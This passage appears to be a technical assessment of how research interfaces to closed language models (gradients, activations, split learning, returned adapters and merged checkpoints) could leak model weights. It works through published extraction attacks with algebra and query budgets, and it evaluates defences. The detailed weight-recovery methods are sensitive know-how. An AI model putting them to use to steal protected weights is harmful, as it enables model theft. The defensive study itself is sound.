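Many overwriting experiments only copy an activation from one prompt into another, so a developer could support them by letting callers name the source instead of supplying a vector. That would block the published attacks in their current form, because they depend on zeros, exact opposites and precisely chosen vectors. If callers could also multiply the copied activation by any factor, they would regain much of their control over the vectors, since a factor of −1 gives the opposite vector and a tiny factor gives the small inputs that the first stage needs. A limit on the length of the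 vectors would not stop Zheng and colleagues' attack, which they designed to work under such a limit.

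## Assessing gradients

Most papers on "gradient leakage" are about training data, not weights. They study federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of their private data. The attacker knows the weights and wants the data. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic attack, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2019. It starts from random inputs and adjusts them until their gradients match the observed ones. It recovered accurate pixels from batches of up to eight small images. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one participant recovers the others' sentences from the combined update. Each time the attacker identifies a sentence,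 they subtract its gradient from the total, which exposes more sentences. The attack recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly.

A research interface reverses the roles, because the caller supplies the text and wants the weights. Attacks that recover data from gradients don't transfer directly, because they check a guess about the data by running the model. The algebra that connects inputs, gradients and weights does carry over, and so does subtracting one gradient from another. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) puts parameter theft and training-data theft in the same category, so an assessor who finds a "gradient attack" in the literature should first check whether the attacker already had the weights.

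### Gradients with respect to inputs

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient with respect to x is w, so a single query gives away every weight. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ·ReLU(Aᵢ·x),

where Aᵢ contains neuron i's incoming weights and wᵢ is its outgoing weight. An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the gradient and an active one contributes wᵢAᵢ, so the gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the active neurons. When the input crosses a neuron's boundary, the gradient therefore changes by exactly that neuron's wᵢAᵢ.

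For the network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), only the first neuron is active at (1, 2), and the gradient is (2, 2). At (2, 1) both neurons are active, and the gradient is (5, −1). The difference, (3, −3), is the second neuron's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight.

Milli and colleagues' algorithm searches for these changes along a random straight line, which crosses each neuron's boundary once. It compares the gradients at the ends and the middle of a segment, keeps a half in which the gradient changes, and repeats until the segment is so short that it probably contains only one boundary. The difference between the gradients at its ends gives one neuron. The algorithm then continues along the line until it has found all h neurons.

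The differences leave the same sign ambiguity as in the output-only attacks. To resolve it, the algorithm queries the network's output at h points across which no neuron changes state, and at their negatives. These 2h outputs give linear equations that determine each neuron's sign.

The whole procedure takes a number of queries proportional to h log h, regardless of the number of inputs d. That is close to the minimum, since the network has dh + h weights and each gradient contains d numbers. With outputs alone, the caller needs at least on the order of dh queries. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), the paper behind Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov's output-only attack, classifies the result as theoretical.

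The guarantee doesn't apply to the reference model's feed-forward blocks. It requires the neurons' incoming weight vectors to be linearly independent, which is impossible for 28,672 neurons with 8,192 inputs. It also requires a caller who can send any vector and an activation function with sharp boundaries, which SiLU lacks.

### What the experiments compared

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method, training a copy to match both the original's predictions and its gradients. They compared it with a copy trained on predictions alone, using image classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

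| Original network | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One layer, MNIST | 1 | About 1,000 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | About a tenth as many | Baseline |

The advantage shrank as the networks became more complex. It also depended on the copy's architecture. Gradients still reduced the number of queries by about 90% when a VGG11 was trained to copy a ResNet-18, but helped very little when the architectures were swapped. They helped more when the caller had no real images. With random noise as input, ten gradient queries produced a copy of the MNIST convolutional network that was 84% accurate, while 10,000 predictions produced one that was 71% accurate.

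These figures measure how accurately the copies classify images, so except for the one-layer network they are evidence about distillation rather than parameter recovery. Comparing methods by number of queries also favours gradients, because a gradient contains at least 784 numbers for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, while a prediction contains ten. For the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, 100 gradients contain at least 307,200 numbers and 10,000 predictions contain 100,000. Gradients would therefore have had no advantage in that test if the budget had counted returned numbers instead of queries.

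*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attacks that exploit explanations of a model's behaviour, describes MEGEX, a later attack that needs no real images. MEGEX reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for a similar attack without gradients. Both attacks train imitations of the original model rather than recovering its weights.

### Gradients at hidden activations

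Inside the network, gradients can expose weights much more directly. Suppose a layer computes y = xW. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, which is the layer's backward signal. The backward pass then computes the gradient with respect to x as

ε = δWᵀ,

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. This has the same form as the equation for activations, so a caller who reads gradients on both sides of a matrix can solve for the matrix by least squares. Split learning, which trains one network divided between two parties, exchanges gradients like these.

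Recovering the down matrix takes fewer gradient readings than activation readings. The backward signal enters the matrix as 8,192 numbers and leaves it as 28,672, so 8,192 independent signals are enough, whereas activations from 28,672 tokens were necessary. The gradient at a neuron's activation doesn't depend on whether the neuron fired, so a caller can also recover the rows of rarely active neurons. Reading the signals on both sides of the matrix takes 604 MB per layer, or 48 GB for all 80 down matrices, which take up 38 GB. The gate and up matrices are easier to recover from activations. A caller with access to both gradients and activations could use each where it works better, so an assessor should treat access to both as read access unless an output cap prevents recovery.

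A caller who can choose the loss can obtain a feed-forward block's down matrix without solving any equations. If the loss is one entry of the residual stream just after the block, its gradient with respect to the block's neurons is one column of the matrix, and 8,192 such losses give the whole matrix. RAND's warning about caller-supplied loss functions therefore applies even to a loss that only returns an activation. A developer can prevent this by accepting only losses computed from the final logits, but the least-squares method would still work.

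### Gradients with respect to weights

The gradient with respect to W has one number for each weight. For a single token it is

∂L/∂W = xᵀδ,

the outer product of the layer's input and its backward signal. The number in row i and column j is xᵢδⱼ. Every row is a multiple of δ and every column is a multiple of x, so the caller can read off both vectors. Only their scale is uncertain, because doubling x and halving δ gives the same product.

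Consider a network that computes h = ReLU(xU) and then y = hW. Let W be the matrix from the earlier example, with rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3), and suppose both neurons are active. The caller sends x = (2, 1) and receives two gradients:

- for U, the rows (8, 10) and (4, 5)
- for W, the rows (1, 2) and (3, 6)

The caller knows x, so dividing the first row for U by 2 gives the backward signal between the layers, ε = (4, 5). The rows for W are multiples of (1, 2). Suppose for now that δ is exactly (1, 2). If the unknown rows of W are (a, b) and (c, d), then ε = δWᵀ gives

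a + 2b = 4 and c + 2d = 5.

A second token with δ = (1, 0) and ε = (2, −1) gives a = 2 and c = −1. Then b = 1 and d = 3, and the caller has W. The columns of the gradient for W also give h up to scale, so with enough tokens the caller can solve for U from the inputs and hidden vectors.

The unknown scale is a small obstacle. In a layer with biases, the bias gradient is δ, which Eltaras and colleagues use to fix the scale. Llama layers have no biases, but the caller can treat each token's scale as one more unknown. In the example, a third token would then determine W up to an overall factor, and one known output would determine that factor.

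For a single token, the gradient of the output matrix is the outer product of the backward signal and the final hidden vector, so it determines each only up to a scale factor. With the usual training loss, the backward signal consists of the model's probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct token's probability. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability, so a caller who also sees the loss can compute the scale factor and recover every log-probability and the exact final hidden vector, even if the interface otherwise hides them.

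The weight gradient for one down matrix takes up 470 MB at 16 bits, although for a single token 36,864 numbers determine all of it. An output cap that counts the full gradient would severely limit the attack. But if callers can choose which values to save, they can get nearly all of the gradient's information from one row and one column. The same structure matters for fine-tuning, since an adapter is in effect a compressed accumulation of gradients.

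### Batches, clipping and noise

Training code normally adds up the gradients for many tokens. If the rows of X are the tokens' inputs and the rows of Δ are their backward signals, the sum is XᵀΔ, and its rank is at most the number of tokens. *DAGER* (2024) uses this to recover training data. When there are fewer tokens than the layer's width, the sum reveals the space that the inputs span, and the attacker can test whether a candidate token lies in it. A caller who wants weights can likewise find the spaces spanned by the inputs and by the backward signals, but can no longer match each input to its backward signal. Once there are enough tokens for the sum to reach full rank, the span gives no information.

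Callers who can submit overlapping batches can easily get around a minimum batch size. They can subtract the gradient of one batch from the gradient of the same batch plus a one-token text, which leaves the gradient for the extra token. Rounding limits this method, since adding one token's gradient may not change a 16-bit sum over thousands of tokens.

Summing also preserves a relationship that follows from the rescaling symmetry. For a ReLU neuron, the sum of each incoming weight times its gradient equals the same sum over the outgoing weights. For example, in 3·ReLU(2x) at x = 1, the output's gradient is 3 with respect to the weight 2 and 2 with respect to the weight 3, so both products are 6.

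This equality holds for a batch of any size. In a Llama block it links each neuron's 16,384 up and down weights, so each summed gradient gives one linear equation per neuron. In exact arithmetic, 16,383 sufficiently varied batches would determine those weights up to one factor per neuron. But the gradients for a single layer would total 15.4 TB, more than a hundred times the size of the model. An output cap is therefore a much better defence than summing gradients over a batch.

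Clipping usually shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit by multiplying every entry by the same factor. This hides the gradient's scale but leaves its direction intact. For a single token, the caller already lacked the scale, so clipping adds almost no protection.

Noise is more useful, because it introduces errors on both sides of the equations. But if the server adds fresh noise to each answer, the caller can average much of it away by repeating queries. Differentially private training combines clipping with noise to hide the contribution of any one training example. Its guarantee does not cover the weights, because they influence every answer. Oksuz and colleagues also stress that differential privacy, rate limits and access controls protect different things.

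### Returning attribution scores instead

Many researchers want gradients only to estimate how much each part of the input or network contributed to an answer. A common attribution score multiplies each entry of an activation by its gradient. If the server returns a score for every entry, a caller who knows the activation can divide by it and recover the gradient wherever the activation isn't zero. If the server adds the 8,192 products for each token and returns only the total, the caller gets one number instead of 8,192. But a caller who can write activations could set all entries but one to zero and obtain one derivative per query.

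Averaging gradients over nearby inputs is a less dependable defense. Milli and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the input, and found practically no difference in how well the copied models learned. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging can't hide its weights. Oksuz and colleagues report that in MEGEX, SmoothGrad and a related averaging method, Integrated Gradients, were useful to the attacker on pictures of clothing and house numbers but less effective on CIFAR-10. Those results all come from imitation attacks on image classifiers, so an assessor shouldn't rely on averaging to protect a transformer's weights.

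### Gradients and transformers

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recovered a transformer's weights from gradients at scale. The attacks on transformer components by Zheng and colleagues, by Shi and Fu, and by Bhattamishra and colleagues use only outputs, probably because these researchers assumed an ordinary query service, which doesn't return gradients. The lack of gradient attacks is only weak evidence that gradients are safe, since gradients would make some of the existing attacks easier.

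Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked two-layer feed-forward blocks in small vision transformers, choosing each block's input and reading its output. Like Shi and Fu, they separated the outputs' curvature, or second derivatives, into contributions from individual neurons. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of the neurons' incoming weights. The average alignment, where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 and 0.94 for the smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU, respectively. After they fitted the remaining weights, a classifier with the copied block agreed with the original on more than 92% of images.

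Hasan and Vassilev had to estimate each second derivative from small differences between outputs. The difference between two gradients would give an entire column of second derivatives, so their 16 matrices of 64 columns would take 2,048 queries instead of 8,193. Rounding would also cause less error, because the caller would divide by the tiny step once instead of twice. At the reference model's width, the output-only method would need 134 million queries around each chosen input, compared with 16,384 gradient queries for each combination of outputs. Gradients could also help Zheng and colleagues' attack, which estimates derivatives by fitting a polynomial to the outputs when it separates the attention heads.

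Gradients that pass through the whole model are much harder to exploit. Each answer from the gradient function RAND suggested for trusted researchers mixes the effects of all 80 layers. Milli and colleagues left open whether their guarantee extends to a network with just one more layer, and the later attacks on deeper ReLU networks have not been shown to work on anything close to a full-size language model. An assessor can treat RAND's function much like a single hook point and count every returned number against the query budget.

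## Using split learning attacks as evidence

Split learning is the best-studied case of two parties exchanging activations and gradients while each keeps its weights private. In the basic version, a client with private data, such as a hospital, holds the first few layers of a network and a server holds the rest. The client runs its data through its layers and sends the resulting activations and the labels to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss, updates its weights and returns the gradient at the boundary between the two parts. The client uses that gradient to update its layers. In another version, the client also keeps the last layers, so it can compute the loss without revealing the labels.

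Split learning is mainly meant to protect the client's data, so most attacks try to recover images or text. A few also copy layers, which makes them more relevant to model theft. A caller of a research interface can see what the server sees by reading activations, and what the client sees by writing activations and reading gradients at the same hook point.

### A server that copies the client's layers

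*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) studies a server that follows the protocol but secretly tries to recover the client's images and layers. The server knows the architecture of those layers but not their weights, and it has no data similar to the client's. It starts with a random image and random weights, then alternates between adjusting the image and adjusting the weights, holding the other fixed, to bring the resulting activations closer to the observed ones. A penalty on rough images steers the search towards natural-looking ones.

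The table shows how accurately a classifier worked with the copied layers, presumably with the server's own layers completing the network.

| Client layers copied | MNIST digits (original 98%) | Fashion-MNIST clothing (original 88%) | CIFAR-10 photographs (original 71%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97.5% | 86.1% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 66.2% | 43.7% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 16.1% | 18.5% |

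This server has a harder problem than a research caller because it doesn't know the inputs. Suppose the client's only layer multiplies its input by a weight w, and the server sees the activation 6. The client might have used w = 2 on the input 3, or w = 3 on the input 2. More activations don't settle the question, because each comes with another unknown input. A research caller who sent the input 3 would know that w = 2. The same kind of ambiguity produces the unknown matrix G in the logit attack.

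UnSplit's failures at greater depth are therefore weak evidence that a research interface is safe. Even where the attack worked, the results are weak evidence of weight recovery, because Erdoğan and colleagues measured how well the copies classified small images, not how close their weights were to the originals.

A server can also build a copy of the client's layers without solving for the inputs. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes PCAT, an attack in which the server attaches a substitute for those layers to its own and trains the substitute on a small set of similar data. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes such an attack by a server that doesn't know the architecture of the client's layers. Because the substitute imitates the client's layers, keeping their architecture secret would not prevent the attack.

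### A server that takes over the training

In the feature-space hijacking attack, the server breaks the protocol by sending the client gradients that don't serve the agreed task. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, assume that the server has no access to the client's architecture or weights, but has public data of the same general kind as the client's. The server trains one network to encode this data and another to decode it. The gradients it sends push the client's layers to produce activations like those of the server's encoder. Once they do, the server's decoder can turn the client's activations back into images.

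The attack produced accurate reconstructions after about 1,000 training steps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 2,000 on Omniglot's handwritten characters and 3,000 on CelebA's face photographs. Giving the client more layers mostly slowed the attack down.

This attack makes the client's layers imitate an encoder the server already has, instead of learning what they otherwise would, so it doesn't recover weights. It also can't work on an interface that serves a fixed model, because nothing the caller sends changes the weights.

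A trick from the same paper is more relevant to interfaces that train a model on a caller's data and return gradients. Pasquini and colleagues studied a malicious client who holds the first and last layers and wants to know what other clients' data looks like. This client needs gradients from the server's layers but doesn't want those layers to change, so it multiplies its gradient by 0.00001 before sending it, and the server's weights barely move. The returned gradient is smaller by the same factor, so the client can multiply it by 100,000 to get the gradient it wanted. A caller could use this trick to collect gradients from an almost unchanged model while appearing to train it.

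### A client that copies the server's layers

*Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack closest to a research interface. In split federated learning, many clients train copies of the first layers in parallel and regularly average them. A malicious client, which knows the exact weights of the first layers and the architecture of the rest, tries to extract the server's layers. It never sees a prediction, but it can send any activation with any label and receive the gradient at the boundary between its layers and the server's.

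Li and colleagues tested five attacks on VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier that was 91.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. The server's weights stayed fixed, and the client could make 100,000 gradient queries. Each cell gives the finished copy's accuracy, then its fidelity.

| Attack | Client's data | 2 layers missing | 5 layers missing | 8 layers missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the server's gradients | Similar images | 92.0% / 99.9% | 80.3% / 84.3% | 12.5% / 12.6% |
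| Use gradients to turn noise into training examples | None | 91.6% / 98.2% | 83.5% / 86.3% | 35.5% / 36.1% |
| Use gradients to train an image generator | None | 91.9% / 98.4% | 84.9% / 87.5% | 18.8% / 18.6% |
| Ordinary training, without gradients | 1,000 real training images | 92.1% / 99.3% | 90.8% / 94.8% | 70.3% / 71.8% |
| Training with gradients as extra guidance | 1,000 real training images | 92.0% / 99.1% | 90.5% / 94.7% | 71.3% / 72.5% |

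The most successful attack when five layers were missing used no gradients, so results like this shouldn't count as evidence of gradient leakage. The attack succeeded because it had 1,000 real images and the known first layers, since training the whole network from scratch on the same images gave only 49.6% accuracy.

Gradient matching is better evidence. With two layers missing, its copy agreed with the original on 99.9% of images, although the client had no real training data. Li and colleagues report that training stopped converging at eight layers, so the collapse there doesn't prove that the gradients contained too little information. The attack also failed with fewer layers missing on some models and tasks than on others. With five missing, it reached 91.9% accuracy on MobileNetV2, compared with the original's 93.8%, but only 1.3% on a 100-class VGG-11.

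A research caller would have an advantage over this client because a research interface normally serves a fixed model, so all the gradients it returns come from the same weights. When Li and colleagues attacked a network that ten other clients were still training, the accuracy of gradient matching with two layers missing fell from 92.0% to 53.1% because the weights changed between gradients.

However, the caller doesn't normally start with exact copies of the other layers. Permission to write activations partly makes up for this, since it lets the caller study the last layers in isolation. If a developer changed only the last layers of a public model, the caller would have everything Li and colleagues' client had. Gradient matching also depended on knowing the architecture. With 10,000 queries and five layers missing, it reached 65.8% when the architecture was correct and at most 18.0% when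 it was slightly different.

### Text recovery from language models

Most attacks on split language models recover the client's text. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (2024) introduced the BiSR attack and tested it on models including LLaMA2-chat-7B and ChatGLM3-6B. The server uses the public weights of the model the client is fine-tuning to train a network that turns activations back into text. It then refines the recovered text until that text would also produce the observed gradients.

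Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measured how much text an attacker can recover from activations, with and without gradients. They split GPT-2 after its sixth layer and gave the attacker the public weights of the first six layers. The attacker used 32 public documents to learn a linear map from activations to tokens, which it used to list 32 candidates for each position. It then ran the candidates through the public layers and kept those whose activations best matched the observed ones. Gradients help because the gradient at one position carries information about the next token. Adding them raised the share of tokens recovered from 94.2% to 97.4%, and the share of 32-token documents recovered without error from 13.7% to 37.8%.

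In split inference, the client sends activations but receives no gradients. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), a simple attacker recovered about 59% of tokens when the client ran two layers, 44% when it ran four and 35% when it ran eight.

Research callers usually write the text they send, so recovering text from activations matters mainly if the interface returns activations for text the caller isn't supposed to see, such as a hidden system prompt or another user's conversation. The caller might not have the public weights these attacks rely on, but could use their own text to learn how activations map to text, then check guesses by sending them through the interface. Developers should therefore withhold activations at the positions of hidden text. This protection is incomplete because attention carries information from hidden text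 into later positions.

### Weight recovery from language models

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who wants the weights of a language model that many participants train and run together. Each participant holds only some of the model's layers, but an attacker who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names could eventually collect them all.

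Their defence repeatedly changes the weights in a way that preserves the model's output. At each boundary, the system picks a random invertible matrix T, then multiplies the outgoing weights on one side by T and the incoming weights on the other side by its inverse. Layers collected at different times then no longer fit together. After 10,000 such changes, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) had moved by less than 0.01 at 32-bit precision. When the researchers joined mismatched layers of Llama 3.2 1B, repairing the model took at least 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch to the same perplexity.

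However, an attacker who sees activations for the same inputs at both times can solve X′ = XT by least squares, which takes very little computation by comparison. Long and colleagues consider matching inputs impractical to obtain in their system, but callers of a research interface choose their prompts and can repeat them at any time.

A developer might rotate the residual stream differently in each session so that callers can't combine readings from different sessions. For the reference model, a caller could undo the rotation with 8,192 independent tokens, or 134 MB of readings, per session. Honest researchers would also have to undo it to compare results between sessions. Like any symmetry, rotation also wouldn't prevent theft within one sufficiently long session.

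### Defences and their costs

Split learning defences usually act during training, so their drawback is a less accurate model. Decorrelation adds a penalty for statistical dependence between the client's inputs and its activations. Li and colleagues instead penalised large weights in the client's layers, to make those layers less useful if stolen. Politis and Pappas tested secret mixup, which blends each activation with a decoy in a ratio of three to one.

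| Defence | Tested on | Effect on the attack | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decorrelation, ten times stronger | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 3 copied layers | Copies still as accurate as the originals | 1.1 and 1.9 points of accuracy |
| Penalty on large weights | VGG-11, 5 copied layers | Copy's accuracy falls from 90.2% to 76.5% | Original's accuracy falls from 91.7% to 85.0% |
| Secret mixup | GPT-2, text recovery | At most 1.5% of documents recovered exactly, but 83–91% of tokens | Perplexity rises by 27–32% |

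Decorrelation didn't stop the hijacking attack either, until the penalty was so large that the network couldn't learn its task. Even then, the server could overcome it by multiplying its own loss by 25. There is no reason to expect decorrelation to protect a language model's weights, because least squares works however weakly a matrix's outputs depend on its inputs, as long as the readings are precise enough. The penalty on weights doesn't transfer well because it works by degrading layers that the attacker already holds.

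Adding noise to the gradients had little effect on text recovery. Politis and Pappas made the noise as strong as the gradients themselves but added none to the activations, and the attacker still recovered 96.8% of tokens. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), they also compressed GPT-2's activations from 768 values per token to between 64 and 256. An attacker who knew the compression method still recovered 19% to 69% of tokens on average, depending on the layer.

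Neither result shows that noise or compression would fail to protect weights. An attacker recovering text can tolerate large errors because they only have to pick the right token from a list, whereas an attacker stealing weights has to average the errors out. A research interface can also add noise only to the values it returns, which leaves the model's accuracy unchanged but makes researchers' measurements less precise.

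Exposing fewer layers is the split learning defence that transfers best to a research interface. UnSplit and the attacks by Li and colleagues both worked less well as the number of unknown layers grew, and *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) found the same for image recovery from a ResNet-20. In split learning, moving the boundary to protect the server's layers leaves the client with fewer layers to protect its data. A developer who holds the whole model doesn't face that trade-off and can remove hook points without reducing the model's accuracy, although researchers lose access to those parts.

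The recovery tests should give the attacker everything the interface returns at once, because an assessor who tests each return value separately could miss a leak like the one in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026). The paper examined a system that trained part of Qwen3-0.6B on an untrusted server and hid 32 real activation vectors among 48 decoys in each message. The system had passed a privacy test that covered only the activations. However, the client also sent gradients to the server, and those for the decoys were exactly zero because the decoys did not affect the loss. The server could therefore pick out the real vectors in all 4,096 messages of every run. Clipping the gradients and adding noise fixed this leak and raised the model's loss by only about 0.01.

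## Assessing hosted fine-tuning and returned adapters

A fine-tuning service trains a model on data the caller supplies and returns a result. The table lists the possible results from least to most revealing. An adapter's rank is the inner dimension of its two thin matrices.

| Return value | What the caller gets | Amount on the reference model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endpoint | Permission to query the tuned model | Depends on what the endpoint returns |
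| Losses | How badly the model predicted the training text | One number per training step |
| Adapter file | The trained matrices B and A | 207 million numbers at rank 16 |
| Merged checkpoint | All the weights, with BA added in | 70.6 billion numbers |

### What services return in late 2026

Google returns only endpoints and training metrics to customers who fine-tune its closed Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers can choose the adapter's size, and a finished job gives them a model name and an endpoint for each saved checkpoint. They also see the loss and the share of tokens predicted correctly at each step. The document describes no weight file among the outputs.

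OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027 and query their tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

Services that fine-tune open models do hand over weights. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.3 70B, and the service writes up to ten checkpoints to the customer's storage. Tinker, a training service from the company Thinking Machines, uses only LoRA to fine-tune open models, some with more than a trillion weights. Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights* explains how to download the adapter. The base models are already public, so these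 services don't set a precedent for services that fine-tune closed models.

Tinker's design is still a useful example of what researchers might ask for. *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, from the University of Virginia, explains that the user's program specifies the data, loss function and optimiser settings. One call computes gradients on Tinker's servers, and another uses them to update the adapter. If a developer offered this interface for a closed model, a caller could choose a loss function, take one training step and download the updated adapter.

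### An adapter as a compressed gradient

LoRA papers usually write a layer as y = Wx, with x and y as column vectors, which reverses the multiplication order used so far. The adapted layer computes y = (W + BA)x. Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter has no effect at first.

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The gradient is then GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) gives the same relation for B with a constant scaling factor, omitted here. Because B starts at zero, the gradient for A is also zero. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, the first step therefore leaves A alone and sets

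B = −ηGAᵀ.

*LoRA and Privacy* (2026) describes the same step for a variant that never updates A.

Suppose the gradient G has rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), A is (1, 1), and the learning rate is 0.1. Then GAᵀ is (3, 9) and B is (−0.3, −0.9). The caller knows the learning rate and divides B by −0.1 to get two numbers, 3 and 9, in place of the gradient's four. The file also contains A, so the caller knows that these numbers are the sums of the rows of G.

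For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix and a rank of 16, B has 131,072 entries, 1/512 as many as the gradient G. A caller who repeated the same one-step job 512 times, with a new random A each time, could reconstruct all of G. If the job trains on a single token, the caller can learn the layer's backward signal up to a scale factor from one run, because G is an outer product and every column of B is a multiple of that signal.

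Longer training makes the file harder to interpret. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training by Various-Grained Low-Rank Projection of Gradients* (2025) restates a theorem that Hao and colleagues proved in 2024. For a small enough learning rate, the total change to W is approximately

−η(G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T)AᵀA,

up to a constant, where G₁ to G_T are the gradients at each step. The caller gets one compressed sum over all the training data. Frequent checkpoints weaken this protection, since subtracting one from the next isolates the steps between them.

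How much B reveals also depends on the optimiser. Most training code uses Adam, which adjusts each entry's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Adam's first step is about the same size for every entry, so after that step B would reveal little more than the signs of GAᵀ.

Even exact gradients don't immediately give the weights. The least-squares method for gradients needs the backward signals on both sides of a matrix. An adapter on the down matrix reveals the signal at its output, but the signal at its input passes through the block's gating before it reaches another adapter. Collecting 8,192 independent signals for the down matrix would also take 8,192 one-token jobs. If each job returned a complete adapter, the files would total 3.4 TB, or 24 times the size of the model.

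### How much one file can reveal

An adapter of rank r for an m × n matrix has (m + n)r entries, as Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, explain. With rank 16 on all seven matrices in each of the reference model's layers, this gives

80 × 161,792 × 16 = 207,093,760 numbers.

That is 0.3% of the number of weights, or 414 MB at 16 bits each. Tinker's default rank of 32 would double the size.

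By the counting argument, a caller would need at least 341 rank-16 adapter files to determine all the weights at 16 bits each. Lossless compression of the weights lowers the minimum to 226 files. The planning figure for the damaged copy, at 1.15 bits per weight, is 25 files.

These counts set an upper limit on what the files could reveal, but they don't describe an attack. The actual leak is probably much smaller, because much of each file is unrelated to the base weights. Matrix A, which makes up 48% of the entries, starts as random numbers, and the changes to both matrices depend partly on the caller's own data.

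### Adapters that start from the base weights

This reassurance depends on how the adapter is initialized. PiSSA (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024) applies the singular value decomposition to each base matrix, puts the components with the largest singular values into BA, and freezes the rest. The model's output is unchanged at first, but the adapter already contains part of the base weights.

Suppose W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its strongest component is a matrix with 1.5 in every position, and the remainder has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). A rank-1 PiSSA adapter starts as the strongest component. If the caller sets a tiny learning rate, training barely changes the adapter, so the returned file contains that component almost exactly. If callers could also choose the rank, an adapter of rank 8,192 would contain every matrix in the reference model's layers in full.

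The strongest components also matter more than their size suggests. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) removed a few of them from models, four per weight matrix by default. This raised Llama 3's perplexity by 8,793 and made GPT-2 repeat itself endlessly. However, a thief with only these components would still lack most of the model.

Developers of a research interface can forbid PiSSA with little loss in fine-tuning performance. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.6% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, when fine-tuned with PiSSA and 67.8% with ordinary LoRA. This gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

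The paper's own method, which starts the adapter from the main directions of gradients collected over 64 training steps, scored 73.9%. This doesn't build base weights into the adapter, but it gives the caller a cleaner summary of the gradients than a random start would. If researchers need this method, the developer should assess the adapter file as it would a returned gradient.

Returning only the change since the start of training would make PiSSA safer, but the columns of that change would still narrow down the directions of the strongest components, though not their strengths. Starting with a random A and a zero B is simpler.

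### Merged checkpoints

A merged checkpoint is a complete, working model, so returning even one gives the caller read access to its weights. Callers can also recover the original base weights, which may matter if the developer fine-tuned the model to make it safer. If they have the matching adapter, they can subtract its weight update, BA, from the merged weights. Without the adapter, they can compare several merged checkpoints that share a base.

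If three models each change a different entry of the same matrix, at least two of them agree at every position, so a majority vote recovers the base matrix. Real adapters change almost every entry, but each changes the matrix along only a few directions. The difference between models 1 and 2 contains the directions changed by either model, and the difference between models 1 and 3 contains those changed by model 1 or model 3. The directions common to both differences are therefore the ones that model 1 changed. If the updates are unrelated, three checkpoints are enough to recover the base in exact arithmetic.

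Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, developed a practical algorithm, Spectral DeTuning, that works on each matrix separately:

1. Average the matrix across the checkpoints to get a first estimate of the base.
2. Subtract the estimate from each checkpoint, and keep only the strongest r components of each difference as a guess at that checkpoint's adapter.
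3. Subtract each guess from its checkpoint, average the results to get a new estimate, and return to step 2.

The algorithm starts with rank 1 and raises the rank whenever progress stalls. In the Stable Diffusion tests, more than 95% of the layers reached high precision this way, compared with fewer than 40% when the algorithm used the full rank from the start.

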